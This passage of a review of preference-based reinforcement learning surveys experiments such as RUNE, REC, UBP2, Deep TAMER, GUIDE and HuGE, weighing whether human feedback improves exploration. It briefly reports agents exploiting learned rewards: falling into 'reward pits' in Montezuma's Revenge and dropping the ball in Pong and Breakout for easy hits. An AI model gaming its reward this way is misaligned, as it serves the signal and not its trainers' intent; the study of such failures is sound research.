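| HalfCheetah (two legs, running) | 635 | 584 | 466 | 234 |
| Quadruped (four legs, walking) | 268 | 175 | 130 | 98 |

PEBBLE's tolerance of wrong labels depends heavily on the task. When the share of wrong labels doubled from 10% to 20%, the HalfCheetah agent lost little of its score, but the Walker agent lost a third. With 40% wrong labels, the agents scored between 63% and 85% lower than with 10%.

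Better reward models can recover some of the loss. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) simulated a crowd of 100 teachers who all judged by the same true reward but had different mixtures of B-Pref's flaws, including accidental mistakes on up to 20% of answers. They added a strong penalty that keeps the reward model's internal description of each situation close to a fixed distribution. This keeps the predicted rewards within a narrow range, so a few contradictory answers cannot change them much. They also gave more weight to the more confident reward models in an ensemble. PEBBLE did poorly with the crowd, and these changes brought it back towards its performance with a perfect teacher.

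B-Pref does little to test exploration. Lee and colleagues chose dense rewards because sparse ones would have added exploration as a separate problem. They also had each agent explore before the teacher gave any feedback, using an automatic bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. They included this stage because an untrained agent moves so aimlessly that a teacher has nothing useful to compare.

B-Pref produced one result that later work on exploration built on. On the four-legged walker, agents learned more when they asked about pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed than when they asked about random pairs, even though the tying teacher called more of those pairs equal. Since disagreement seemed to help agents choose useful questions, it might also help them choose which behaviors to try.

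### Exploring where reward models disagree

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a method named RUNE. It works as follows:

1. Train three reward models on the same answers, starting each from different random settings and feeding it the answers in different random batches.
2. For every state and action, average the three predictions.
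3. Add a bonus equal to the standard deviation of the predictions multiplied by a weight w.
4. Train the agent on the sum, and shrink w a little at each training step.

The weight after t steps is w = 0.05 × (1 − ρ)^t, where ρ is the rate of shrinkage.

Suppose the three models predict rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for one action, and all predict 0.5 for another. Both averages are 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 0.245 for the first action and zero for the second, so at the start of training their totals are 0.512 and 0.500. The agent therefore favours the first action. If it tries that action, the teacher may judge a clip of it, and the answer should bring the three models' predictions closer together.

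The bonus is small enough that an action all three models rated at 0.52 would beat both. Its weight also decays, halving about every 6,900 steps with ρ at 0.0001, one of the three rates that Liang and colleagues tried. The models' disagreement also shrinks as more answers come in.

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on MetaWorld, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, with a teacher that made no errors. They added the bonus to PEBBLE on six tasks and to PrefPPO on a seventh. These are the average final success rates over five runs, with the smaller of the two answer budgets they tried for each task:

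| Task | Answers | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Close | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Window Close | 500 | 86% | 99% |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Button Press (PrefPPO) | 10,000 | 35% | 51% |

The gains are all in the same direction, but five runs is a small sample. The 80% for Door Close has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. With twice as many answers, agents reached 100% on Door Close and Door Open with or without the bonus.

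The more important comparison is with exploration methods that ignore the teacher. Liang and colleagues tested PEBBLE with three other bonuses: one for visiting a wide range of states, one for situations in which a model of the world predicted the next state badly, and one for situations in which five such models disagreed. All three helped, but RUNE's agents learned faster on every task compared. Liang and colleagues show this with learning curves and give no table of final scores for the rival bonuses.

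Of the experiments with simulated teachers, this one comes closest to showing that feedback improves exploration, because a signal derived from feedback guided the agent better than novelty did. But every agent in the comparison was already learning from feedback. The experiment shows that agents make better use of a teacher's answers when they explore in the right places. It does not show that an agent explores better with a teacher than without one.

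RUNE's advantage may also depend on the teacher answering correctly. Li and colleagues ran both RUNE and plain PEBBLE with 10% of the teacher's answers flipped at random. RUNE averaged higher on three of the six tasks and lower on the other three, and most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. One possible reason is that wrong answers contradict correct ones, so the reward models can disagree about behaviour that the teacher has already judged many times. Sending the agent back to that behaviour would then teach it little.

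### From robot arms to acrobatic flight

Merk and colleagues applied a similar bonus to a harder problem. They trained a simulated drone to fly continuous vertical loops, using 1,000 answers from a program that compared clips by an engineered reward. PrefPPO reached an average best score of 239 over three runs, which is 55.2% of the 432 reached by an agent trained directly on the engineered reward. Their own method, REC, reached 382, or 88.4%.

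REC makes three changes to PrefPPO. It accounts for the reward models' uncertainty when it predicts which clip the teacher will prefer. It adds a random bonus that tends to be larger where the models disagree more. Before each round of retraining, it resets the worst of its five reward models, which keeps the models from all converging on the same predictions.

Merk and colleagues added these changes one at a time. The new way of predicting preferences raised the score from 239 to 281. Adding the exploration bonus lowered it to 154, and adding the resets raised it to 382. On an easier walking task, the bonus raised the score from 778 to 829. Merk and colleagues credited the bonus with one of the largest gains on both tasks, but the scores for the loops do not support that. They did not report a version with resets and no bonus, so the bonus may have contributed nothing to the final result.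 Each version had three runs, and most had standard deviations above 150, so even the order of the versions could be partly luck.

These scores also benefit from the simulated set-up, because each is the highest engineered reward that an agent reached at any point in training. When a person supplied the answers instead, no such score could be used to pick the best version of the agent, so the person had to choose which one to keep.

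Agents trained in simulation with the engineered reward, PrefPPO or REC all flew loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training, as did one trained with REC on a person's answers. The engineered reward involved no preferences, so these flights do not show that preferences made the policies more robust. Preferences did let a person teach a vertical figure-eight for which nobody had written a reward.

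### Exploring the world or the teacher's wishes

*UBP2* tested the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Its agent learns a model of how the world responds to its actions and uses it to simulate many sequences of actions. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward plus the bonuses for uncertainty about the world and about the reward, and a third bonus for uncertainty about the value of what follows the sequence. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. Once it has received all the answers it is allowed, it stops planning and follows a policy it has learned.

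The experiments covered ten MetaWorld tasks with an error-free simulated teacher, one million steps per task and answer budgets taken from earlier studies. The measure was the success rate averaged over all of training, which favours agents that learn early. UBP2 averaged 76.1%, compared with 60.8% for RUNE. The same planner averaged 62.6% without the uncertainty bonuses and UBP2's method of choosing questions, so planning alone explains little of the gain. The improvement was largest on Drawer Open, where UBP2 scored 77.7% and RUNE 35.9%. RUNE did slightly better on one task, pressing a coffee machine's button.

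The researchers then removed one part of UBP2 at a time:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full UBP2 | 76.1% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about the reward | 75.5% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about later value | 74.3% |
| No bonus for uncertainty about the world | 69.8% |
| No special method of choosing questions | 69.3% |

Removing the bonus for uncertainty about the world, which needs no teacher, lowered performance by more than six points, while removing the bonus that resembles RUNE's made almost no difference. This fits poorly with the earlier finding that disagreement about rewards guides exploration better than disagreement about the world. The discrepancy may come from planning, since an agent that plans by predicting the future depends on an accurate model of the world, and PEBBLE has no such model.

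In UBP2, uncertainty about the reward was more useful for choosing questions than for guiding exploration. The system asks the teacher about pairs of clips that seem promising and have uncertain rewards, and removing this selection method hurt performance the most.

### Using uncertainty to stay away

A pessimistic agent treats the same uncertainty as a reason to avoid an action. Of the two actions in the RUNE example, it would choose the one with three predictions of 0.5, because the other, whose predictions differ, might be worth only 0.2.

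In *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a cautious agent of this kind on a fixed set of recordings. Their method assigns less uncertainty to a recording that won 75 of 100 comparisons than to one that won 3 of 4, although both have the same success rate. The reward model predicts a range of rewards for each situation, and the range is wider where comparisons are scarce. The agent then learns to maximise the average of its worst outcomes instead of the average of all of them.

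Xu and colleagues tested a cautious agent in mazes that contained a risky region, where random noise disturbed the agent's movements. In one maze, the cautious agent spent an average of 5 steps per episode in the risky region, compared with 121 for an agent trained on preferences in the usual way. The cautious agent's average reward was about the same (65 against 63), and its average over the worst tenth of episodes was better (53 against 42). With a simulated four-legged robot, the cautious agent's average reward was lower (−1,896 against −1,815), but its average over the worst tenth was better (−2,215 against −3,092).

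The program that generated the labels in these experiments used both the true reward and the number of steps each recording spent in the risky region, so the labels already carried information about the danger. The test was fair because all the agents learned from the same labels, but it does not show that a few comparisons between recordings would have revealed the danger without that information. The noise was also present when the researchers collected the recordings, so the agents did not face new conditions.

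RUNE's agent and the cautious agent respond to uncertainty in opposite ways, so making an agent more cautious does not show that feedback improves exploration.

### Errors that depend on the clip

B-Pref's mistaken teacher gets one answer in ten wrong, regardless of what the clips show. People seem more likely to make mistakes when two clips look alike or when an important detail is hard to see. Li and colleagues therefore flipped answers according to the content of the clips. They tested errors on pairs with similar movements, on pairs in which one body used its motors much harder than the other, and on pairs that the current reward model rated almost equally, as well as combinations of these.

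They used these errors to test RIME, a method designed to handle random errors. RIME compares each answer with the reward model's prediction, keeps answers that roughly agree, and discards or reverses those that strongly disagree. This catches many random errors, because they often contradict a confident prediction. Errors are harder to catch when the two options are nearly equal, because the reward model has no confident prediction for them to contradict.

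This weakness was severe on HalfCheetah. With 30% of answers wrong, RIME's agents scored 473 when the errors were random and 182 when they fell on close choices. With 40% wrong, the scores were 309 and 2. But on Walker with 30% wrong, agents scored higher when errors were tied to motor effort (625) than when they were random (363), so RIME can apparently learn to recognise some patterns of error. The tests covered three bodies and eight patterns of content-dependent error, one of them designed to get past RIME's filter. Content-dependent errors led to lower scores than random errors in 20 of 24 comparisons at the 10% level, 11 at the 20% level, and 18 and 16 at the two higher levels.

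Li and colleagues also concluded that methods without a filter often do better than RIME. They compared it with three such methods, including PEBBLE and RUNE, and found that RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. But if all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so RIME did better than that on Walker and Quadruped. Compared with PEBBLE alone, on the seven content-dependent patterns that were not designed to defeat the filter, RIME had the higher average score in 20 of 28 cases on Walker and 24 of 28 on Quadruped, but in only 10 of 28 on HalfCheetah. So a filter built for random errors usually helps with other kinds too, but on some tasks it makes performance worse.

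A high error rate can also make a teacher look worse than it is. Li and colleagues used a small AI model that can interpret images as the teacher for a simple task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The model got 45.8% of the comparisons wrong, barely better than tossing a coin, yet the agent learned the task fairly well. It scored −201, while an agent trained with random errors at the same rate scored −2,237 (closer to zero is better). Most of the model's errors were on images where the pole stood at nearly the same angle, so it hardly mattered which one the reward model learned to prefer. On a harder task, pushing a ball into a goal, the same model's answers were almost random and the agent failed.

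Errors are easier to handle when their pattern is known. Li and colleagues gave the learning algorithm the error rate and the information that errors fell on similar clips. The algorithm could then ignore the most suspect answers, and on Walker its agents consistently outperformed those trained with RIME alone. Doing the same with human answers would require knowing where and how often people make mistakes, and Li and colleagues left the user studies that might establish this to future work.

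## Experiments in which people's judgements become the reward

A simulated teacher can only pass on what its reward function contains. A person may know more, for instance that an early step leads towards a goal the agent has never reached. Researchers can test whether this knowledge helps by replacing the simulated teacher with people and keeping the rest of the experiment the same.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used people's judgements to train agents in video games and simulated robotics. Their agents are primitive by present standards, but much later work, including the RLHF used on chatbots, follows the same design. While the agent practises, a person watches pairs of clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The reward model learns from these answers using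 the Bradley–Terry formula, adjusted to assume that one answer in ten is random.

The reward model averages the predictions of three networks, and the system mostly shows people the pairs on which the three disagree. People judge pairs more often at the start of training than later.

Most of the people were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They took three to five seconds per answer and gave 700 answers for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, which took between half an hour and five hours. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score so that the networks could not read the reward from it. For comparison, they trained some agents with an error-free simulated teacher and others directly on the true reward. The comparison results are averages of five runs for the robots and three for the games, but each result from human feedback comes from a single run.

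On the eight robot tasks, 700 answers were enough to nearly match agents trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task, except on Ant, a four-legged walker, where they did clearly better. The instructions had helped by telling the contractors to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less effective. The helpful knowledge therefore came from whoever wrote the instructions, and that person could perhaps have written a better bonus instead.

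The seven games were harder. Agents trained on simulated answers matched or came close to those trained on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong, approached them more slowly on Seaquest and Q\*bert, and never matched them on Space Invaders and Breakout. Human answers usually worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often no better than 40% fewer simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggested this was because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other, and worked uneven hours, which bunched their answers around a few stages of training. On Q\*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of under two seconds are hard to follow in that game.

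### Enduro and the value of partial progress

Among the games, the only clear success for human answers was Enduro, a racing game in which the player tries to overtake other cars. An agent that presses buttons at random rarely passes a car, so A3C, the learning algorithm used for the games, struggled even when it received the true score. Simulated answers based on that score were no easier to learn from. The contractors, however, tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their answers outperformed A3C trained on the true score.

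The only goals in the written instructions for Enduro were to pass as many cars as possible and not be passed. So, unlike on Ant, the people judging seem to have come up with the idea of partial credit themselves. This makes Enduro the best example in these experiments of human judgement making up for poor exploration.

But the advantage depended on the algorithm. Christiano and colleagues noted that their result was only comparable to that of DQN, another standard algorithm, trained on the game's score without any human help. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained DQN with a simulated teacher. It scored 1,600 on Enduro, whereas A3C with a simulated teacher had scored 0 and an expert human player averaged 641. Changing the algorithm solved the problem without any human hints. DQN stores its experience and learns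 from it repeatedly, so it may get more out of a rare lucky overtaking. On BeamRider, however, DQN scored only 3,000, while A3C had scored 10,000.

The Enduro result is also a game score from one run. Christiano and colleagues did not report how often the agent approached other cars or how many different situations it reached, so the evidence that it explored better is indirect. They also did not train an agent on a hand-written reward for closing in on the car ahead, which would express much the same idea as the contractors' answers and might have worked equally well.

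### Games that are hard to explore

Ibarz and colleagues included Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because these games are especially hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past ladders, ropes and a moving enemy to reach a key before scoring any points.

Agents that learned only from a simulated teacher made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, even with 6,800 answers. A teacher that judges by the score can't tell which of two failed attempts is better, as in the corridor with twenty doors.

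Demonstrations solved much of this problem. Ibarz and colleagues trained the agent on a few episodes of expert play from each game before it started practising. Using only a fifth of these recordings, typically a single episode, improved the results considerably. With all the demonstrations, simulated answers and some automatic comparisons that ranked the expert above the early agent, the agents reached 3,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 on Private Eye. Agents with the same demonstrations and the true score reached 4,640 and 42,500, so access to the true score mattered much less than the demonstrations.

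A person might still do better than the simulated teacher on such games, because a person can see that climbing towards the key is progress even when it earns no points. Ibarz and colleagues thought this was reasonable to expect, and they found that people did favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. But the agents did not explore more as a result. They fell into what the researchers called "reward pits", repeating the approved behaviour without making progress.

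This resembles the loops that Knox and Stone found, since an agent may get more reward by repeating an approved step towards the ladder than by climbing it. The problem may not have arisen in Enduro because an agent that keeps gaining on the car ahead will soon pass it.

Other human preferences also caused unwanted behaviour. On Montezuma's Revenge, people marked down clips in which the character died, although dying does not lower the score, and the agent became passive. On Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. Agents trained on human answers did better than those trained on simulated answers on BeamRider, clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about the same on most of the other games.

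Human mistakes explain part of the gap. Between 5% and 10% of the human answers were wrong. When the researchers gave a simulated teacher similar error rates, performance dropped substantially on Montezuma's Revenge but little on most other games.

The reward pits are unusually direct evidence about exploration, and they count against the claim that human feedback improves it. But they come from few runs, and all the agents that learned from people had also learned from demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues did not test whether a patient person could guide an agent through Montezuma's Revenge using preferences alone.

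### Scoring the agent while it acts

People can also watch an agent live and score what it does, instead of comparing recordings. A model learns to predict the scores and supplies a predicted score whenever the person gives none. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) used this approach in *Deep TAMER* to train an agent to play Atari Bowling from screen images.

People who score an agent as it plays always respond a little late, so Deep TAMER applies each score to everything the agent did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. The agent always takes the action with the highest predicted score, without planning ahead or using the game's points.

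With 15 minutes of human feedback, Deep TAMER's agents played Bowling better than people did, and often better than their own trainers. Several general-purpose agents that had learned from the game's points for days scored only 35 to 70 out of a possible 270. Deep TAMER learned much faster, but it also had a head start, because the researchers had already trained its image-processing network on frames from random play.

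The agent has no exploration strategy of its own. It repeats an action until a person's disapproval lowers the action's predicted score below that of an alternative, so the trainer in effect decides when the agent tries something else. This approach suits Bowling because a person can judge a throw within seconds. The reported game scores are evidence of faster learning, but they don't measure how widely the agent searched.

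Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, let people give a continuous score by moving a mouse pointer over a scale. At each step the agent receives

reward = human score + task reward

where the task reward is sparse. After ten minutes the person stops, and a model that has learned to imitate the scores takes over for another ten. The human scores are not potential-based, so they can change which policy is best.

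In a study by Zhang and colleagues, fifty people who knew nothing about the algorithm or the tasks trained agents on three tasks: a version of Bowling, Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek. In Find Treasure, the agent searches a maze but can see only the parts it has been near. It earns 10 points for finding the treasure and loses 1 for each step. In Hide-and-Seek, it must catch an opponent that runs away. The researchers reported a success rate up to 30% higher than the same kind of learning achieved without people.

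On the two maze tasks, they also trained agents with a dense hand-written reward for exploring while the target was out of sight and for getting closer once it was visible. They described this as an upper limit for their method, since the hand-written reward has no errors or delay. It is a more demanding comparison than the sparse reward.

### Turning scores into preferences

GUIDE's imitation model has to learn from inconsistent scores, because the same person may give very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times in a ten-minute session. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, suspected that people's scores are more consistent over a few seconds than over a whole session. They used this idea to get a better reward model from the scores that the 50 participants had already given in the GUIDE experiments.

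The method takes ten consecutive scores, which cover about five seconds, and compares every pair. The behaviour with the higher score counts as preferred, but a difference of less than 5% of the scale counts as a tie. On GUIDE's scale from −1 to 1, scores of 0.30 and 0.36 are a tie, while 0.55 is preferred to 0.30. The window then moves forward by one score and the method compares the pairs again. Ten scores give 45 pairs, and a ten-minute session gives more than 10,000 different pairs without any further work from the person. A reward model then learns from these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula.

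This gives each participant a separate reward model, whose quality is limited by that participant's scores. Ji and Chen therefore added a second stage that combines the models' ratings. They label each pair with the fraction of the 50 models that rate the first piece of behaviour higher, counting a model as half if it rates the two about equally. If 30 models rate the first higher, 10 rate the second higher and 10 rate them about equally, the label is (30 + 5) / 50, or 0.7. A final reward model learns from these labels, which record how much the models' ratings differed as well as which behaviour more models rated higher.

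Ji and Chen tested both versions on GUIDE's three tasks. All the agents that learned from people began with the same phase of live human scoring, which lasted five minutes for Bowling and ten for the maze tasks. They then trained without people for another 15 or 50 minutes, using GUIDE's imitation model, the single-person preference model or the pooled one. Ji and Chen averaged each result over five runs and presented the comparisons as learning curves, with few exact figures.

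The single-person version did better than GUIDE on all three tasks when the scores came from the 15 participants who did best on a set of cognitive tests. With all 50 participants, it did slightly worse than GUIDE on Find Treasure. The pooled version did best in both groups, and about as well with all 50 as with the top 15. On both maze tasks, it also beat the dense hand-written reward that Zhang and colleagues had considered an upper limit.

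This is the strongest result here for human judgement over a hand-written reward, but the pooled version took far more human effort. Each agent trained with GUIDE used ten minutes of one person's attention, while the pooled model for a maze task used 50 people's, or more than eight hours in total. An engineer with eight hours could probably improve a reward based on distance and area explored. How the data were combined did matter. The pooled votes did better on the maze tasks than a single reward model trained on everyone's pairs at once, but the reverse was true on Bowling.

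Pref-GUIDE provides only indirect evidence about exploration. In examples from Find Treasure, the pooled votes favoured an agent that moved around the maze over one that stalled near the start. But even a fully trained agent has to search the maze, because that is the task, so these votes are weak evidence about exploration during training. Ji and Chen measured how well the agents performed, not how many kinds of behaviour they tried, and did not compare the human-trained agents with one that had an automatic novelty bonus.

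### Smaller studies of ratings and group comparisons

A review of research from 2012 to 2024 found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed preference-learning algorithms on people other than themselves (cited in Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*).

In one study, eight participants rated recorded clips of two simulated robots: Reacher, an arm that has to touch a target, and Hopper, a single leg that hops forward. Seven rated Reacher and six rated Hopper, with 100 ratings per person used for training. Participants chose how many grades to use, and their scales ranged from 4 to 12 grades.

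The method, R4, uses only the order of the grades. It takes one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by predicted total reward, and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its grade. If three clips have grades 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, and the average penalty is two thirds. The older method used for comparison assigns each grade a fixed band of predicted reward, which pushes clips with the same grade towards the same value.

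Agents trained with R4 averaged −27.7 on Reacher and 1,410 on Hopper, compared with −44.6 and 724 for the older method. Both differences were statistically significant. Participants found the work easy, with an average workload of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The study did not test exploration, because participants rated clips from an agent that had been learning from the true reward and had already found the good behaviour. A hand-written reward also seems to have worked better than people's ratings on Reacher. The recorded attempts there averaged −13.3, well above the final score of the agents trained on ratings, although the comparison is rough because the two sets of agents trained separately.

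Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to collect more preferences per minute. Their interface arranges clips by similarity on a circular chart, and the user selects two groups and says which is better. Comparing a group of eight with a group of five produces eight preferences. When the researchers tried using every possible pair, which would be 40 in this example, agents often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

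Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning trained Hopper with this group interface and with ordinary pairs, spending 21 minutes on feedback each time. With groups, they gave 86.7% more preferences and had a slightly lower error rate (10.8% against 12.8%). The resulting agents averaged 1,043 points, compared with 648 for ordinary pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Seven of the ten participants got a better agent from the group interface, though participants found it harder to use.

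Kompatscher and colleagues also reported a 69.34% gain in final reward, but only with simulated users on six tasks. The simulated user of the group interface chose its groups by their true average reward, which a real user would have to judge by eye. When the researchers limited every method to the same number of preferences, the advantage over ordinary pairs was no longer significant, so much of the gain may come from collecting more preferences.

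In the interface's "exploration view", the user explores by browsing clips the agent has already produced, which could help them notice a rare and promising attempt. The study measured scores, errors and the number of preferences, not whether the agent reached more states. It compared two ways of collecting preferences and did not include an agent trained on Hopper's hand-written reward.

### A reward from brain signals

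People may be able to give feedback without pressing anything. When someone sees a robot make a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic brain response. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a classifier to estimate the probability p that a recording contains this response. They gave the agent a reward of 1 − p, combined with rewards and penalties from the task. If the classifier estimates an 80% chance of a perceived error, the brain-signal part of the reward is 0.2.

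The agent controlled a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. Kim and colleagues trained agents with recordings from 12 people, five times for each person. These were the average success rates in the last third of training:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sparse task reward | 0% |
| Task reward and brain signals | 39% |
| Dense hand-written reward | 54% |

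The dense hand-written reward did better on average, though results varied greatly between runs. The brain-signal agents learned a task on which agents given the sparse reward learned almost nothing. But the experiment measured success and the arm's path, which do not show whether the agents explored more widely or received a more informative reward for what they already tried.

A more basic problem with counting this as human feedback is that the 12 people never saw the simulated arm. Their brain recordings came from an older experiment with a different robot, and Kim and colleagues replayed them during training. A recording can't react to a new movement, so something in the simulation had to determine whether the agent received a recording with a perceived error or one without. Kim and colleagues do not explain how they matched recordings to movements. If they used a rule about which movements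 were correct, the useful information came from that rule, and the recordings mainly added realistic noise.

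## Experiments in which people's judgements only direct exploration

A reward defines which behaviour is best and guides the agent's search for it. When people's judgements serve as the reward, they have to perform both functions, which is why agents on Montezuma's Revenge repeated approved steps without getting any further. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) separates the two functions. In its method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), people's answers affect only where the agent explores, and the agent learns how to act from its own experience.

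In HuGE, people's answers influence the agent only by directing its exploration, so any benefit they bring must come from better exploration. This makes HuGE a cleaner test of the claim that human feedback improves exploration than the experiments in which judgements became the reward.

### How HuGE works

HuGE applies to tasks whose goal is a state, such as a robot standing in a particular room or three blocks stacked in a certain order. Its policy takes the goal as an extra input, so the same policy can head for any state. Training repeats these steps:

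1. From time to time, a person looks at two states the agent has visited and says which is closer to the goal.
2. A model learns from these answers to estimate each state's distance from the goal.
3. The agent picks a state it has visited before, favouring those with a small estimated distance, and uses its current policy to go back there.
4. When it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time, it acts at random for a while.
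5. It trains its policy on everything it did.

The idea of returning to an earlier state before exploring comes from Go-Explore, the method in *First return, then explore* (2020). Go-Explore chooses the state using hand-written rules, such as favouring places the agent has rarely visited. HuGE replaces those rules with people's answers.

The distance model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with distances in place of rewards. If the model puts two states at distances d₁ and d₂ from the goal, the probability that a person calls the first one closer is

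P = e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂))

The minus signs ensure that states people call closer get smaller distances. Training minimises the loss

L = −Σ [y · log P + (1 − y) · log(1 − P)]

where the sum runs over all answers, and y is 1 if the person called the first state closer and 0 if they chose the second.

The agent then picks a state s to return to with probability

p(s) = e^(−α·d(s)) / Σ e^(−α·d(s′))

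where the sum runs over the visited states. The number α sets how far the agent trusts the distance model. Suppose it has visited three states, at estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3. With α at 0 it picks each a third of the time. With α at 1 it picks the nearest 67% of the time and the farthest 9%, and with α at 5 it picks the nearest 99% of the time. Torne and colleagues call α a temperature, although a temperature usually works the other way round, with higher values making the choice more random.

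The last step uses hindsight relabelling. If the agent sets out for the kitchen but ends up in the bedroom, its actions are still an example of how to get to the bedroom. HuGE labels them with that goal and trains the policy to repeat them when the bedroom is the goal. This step uses neither rewards nor human answers.

### Results with simulated answers

Torne and colleagues first tested HuGE on six simulated tasks, using a simulated teacher that judged by a hand-written reward. Two tasks involved finding a way through rooms or a maze. In the others, a robot arm had to push a puck around walls, open three parts of a kitchen in order, stack three blocks, or build a small castle (the Bandu task). These are the average final distances from the goal over four runs, where smaller is better and each task has its own scale:

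| Task | HuGE | Hindsight learning alone | Preferences as reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 29.6 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pusher | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 11.72 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Block stacking | 0.0 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Bandu | 0.36 | 12.87 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

HuGE did far better than hindsight learning alone, which neither uses human guidance nor returns to earlier states. Measuring the contribution of the guidance requires a comparison with an agent that also returns to earlier states but picks them by novelty. Torne and colleagues ran such an agent only in Four Rooms, where it ended at an average distance of 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.18. They also mapped where agents went on a floor with nine rooms. Hindsight learning alone never found the target room. The novelty-seeking agent found it after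 exploring every room, and the guided agent found it much faster. This is direct evidence about exploration, which most experiments with human rewards lacked, but it comes from small navigation tasks.

The dense reward in the last column is the same hand-written reward that produced the simulated answers. The answers therefore contained no extra information, yet HuGE did better on most tasks. This suggests that a crude reward can usefully guide exploration even when it is a poor goal for the agent. But the comparison also changes the learning algorithm, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from separating guidance from the goal. The benefit doesn't depend on people, since the agent did about as well when the researchers replaced the learned distances with an exact hand-written distance function.

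### Results with real people

For the kitchen task, Torne and colleagues collected 2,678 answers from 109 volunteers in 13 countries, mostly without relevant expertise. Thirty answers took a volunteer less than two minutes on average, so the whole set took about three hours. Training continued whether or not anyone was answering. The agent learned faster than with simulated answers, perhaps because people noticed progress that the hand-written reward did not measure. However, the instructions listed the three parts of the kitchen to open and included a video of a successful attempt, so the volunteers did not have to work out what counted as progress.

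Repeating the experiment with 1,670 answers from four people gave worse results than using the crowd's answers. This suggests that mixing many people's judgements did no harm, but the crowd had also given 60% more answers, which may explain the difference.

The researchers then trained a physical robot arm on two tasks. It learned to pick up socks and move them with about 130 answers over 20 hours of training (an appendix gives 30 hours), and to draw the letter U with 150 answers over 6 hours. That is very little human effort, but the robot also started with five demonstrations for each task. HuGE trains the policy on these and also turns them into comparisons, treating each moment of a demonstration as closer to the goal than every earlier one. A drawing attempt lasted 12 steps, so five full-length demonstrations would supply more than 300 comparisons, at least twice as many as the person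 gave. The researchers did not train a robot from the same demonstrations without further answers, so the experiment does not show how much the answers added.

A simulated agent can start each attempt from the same place, but on a real robot somebody or something has to put the objects back. Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, found that without these resets HuGE often chose states the agent could not reach from where it was, and the agent got trapped. Their version, GEAR, chooses only among states that the agent's experience suggests it can reach from its current position. If there are none, the agent explores at random. The agent also alternates between heading for the goal and heading back to the start.

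GEAR used 453 answers from 40 online workers over 8 hours to train a wheeled robot to cross a furnished room, and 200 answers from 22 workers over an hour to train an arm to push a bowl. Each robot began with about ten demonstrations, and someone freed the bowl from a corner roughly every half hour. In a simulated Four Rooms task, answers from online workers worked about as well as answers from experts. But Balsells and colleagues checked workers' understanding of the task with questions whose answers were known, and excluded 12 of the 78 workers, so the result doesn't show how well unfiltered answers would work.

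### What wrong answers can and cannot change

Torne and colleagues argued that wrong answers slow HuGE down without corrupting what it learns. If a mistake makes a dead end look promising, the agent goes there and acts at random, which wastes time but still teaches it a correct route to that place. Every other visited state still has some chance of being selected, so the agent will eventually try elsewhere. If the answers had been used as the reward, the agent might have stayed in the dead end for good.

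HuGE tolerated wrong labels well in Four Rooms, where one experiment added random noise to the distances used to generate the simulated answers. The start is about 1.6 units from the goal, so noise of size 1 is severe. With that noise, the learned distances had three low points, only one of which was at the goal, but the agent still learned to reach it. Agents needed more steps to succeed as the noise increased. They also succeeded, though more slowly, when the distance model stopped learning before they had reached the final room.

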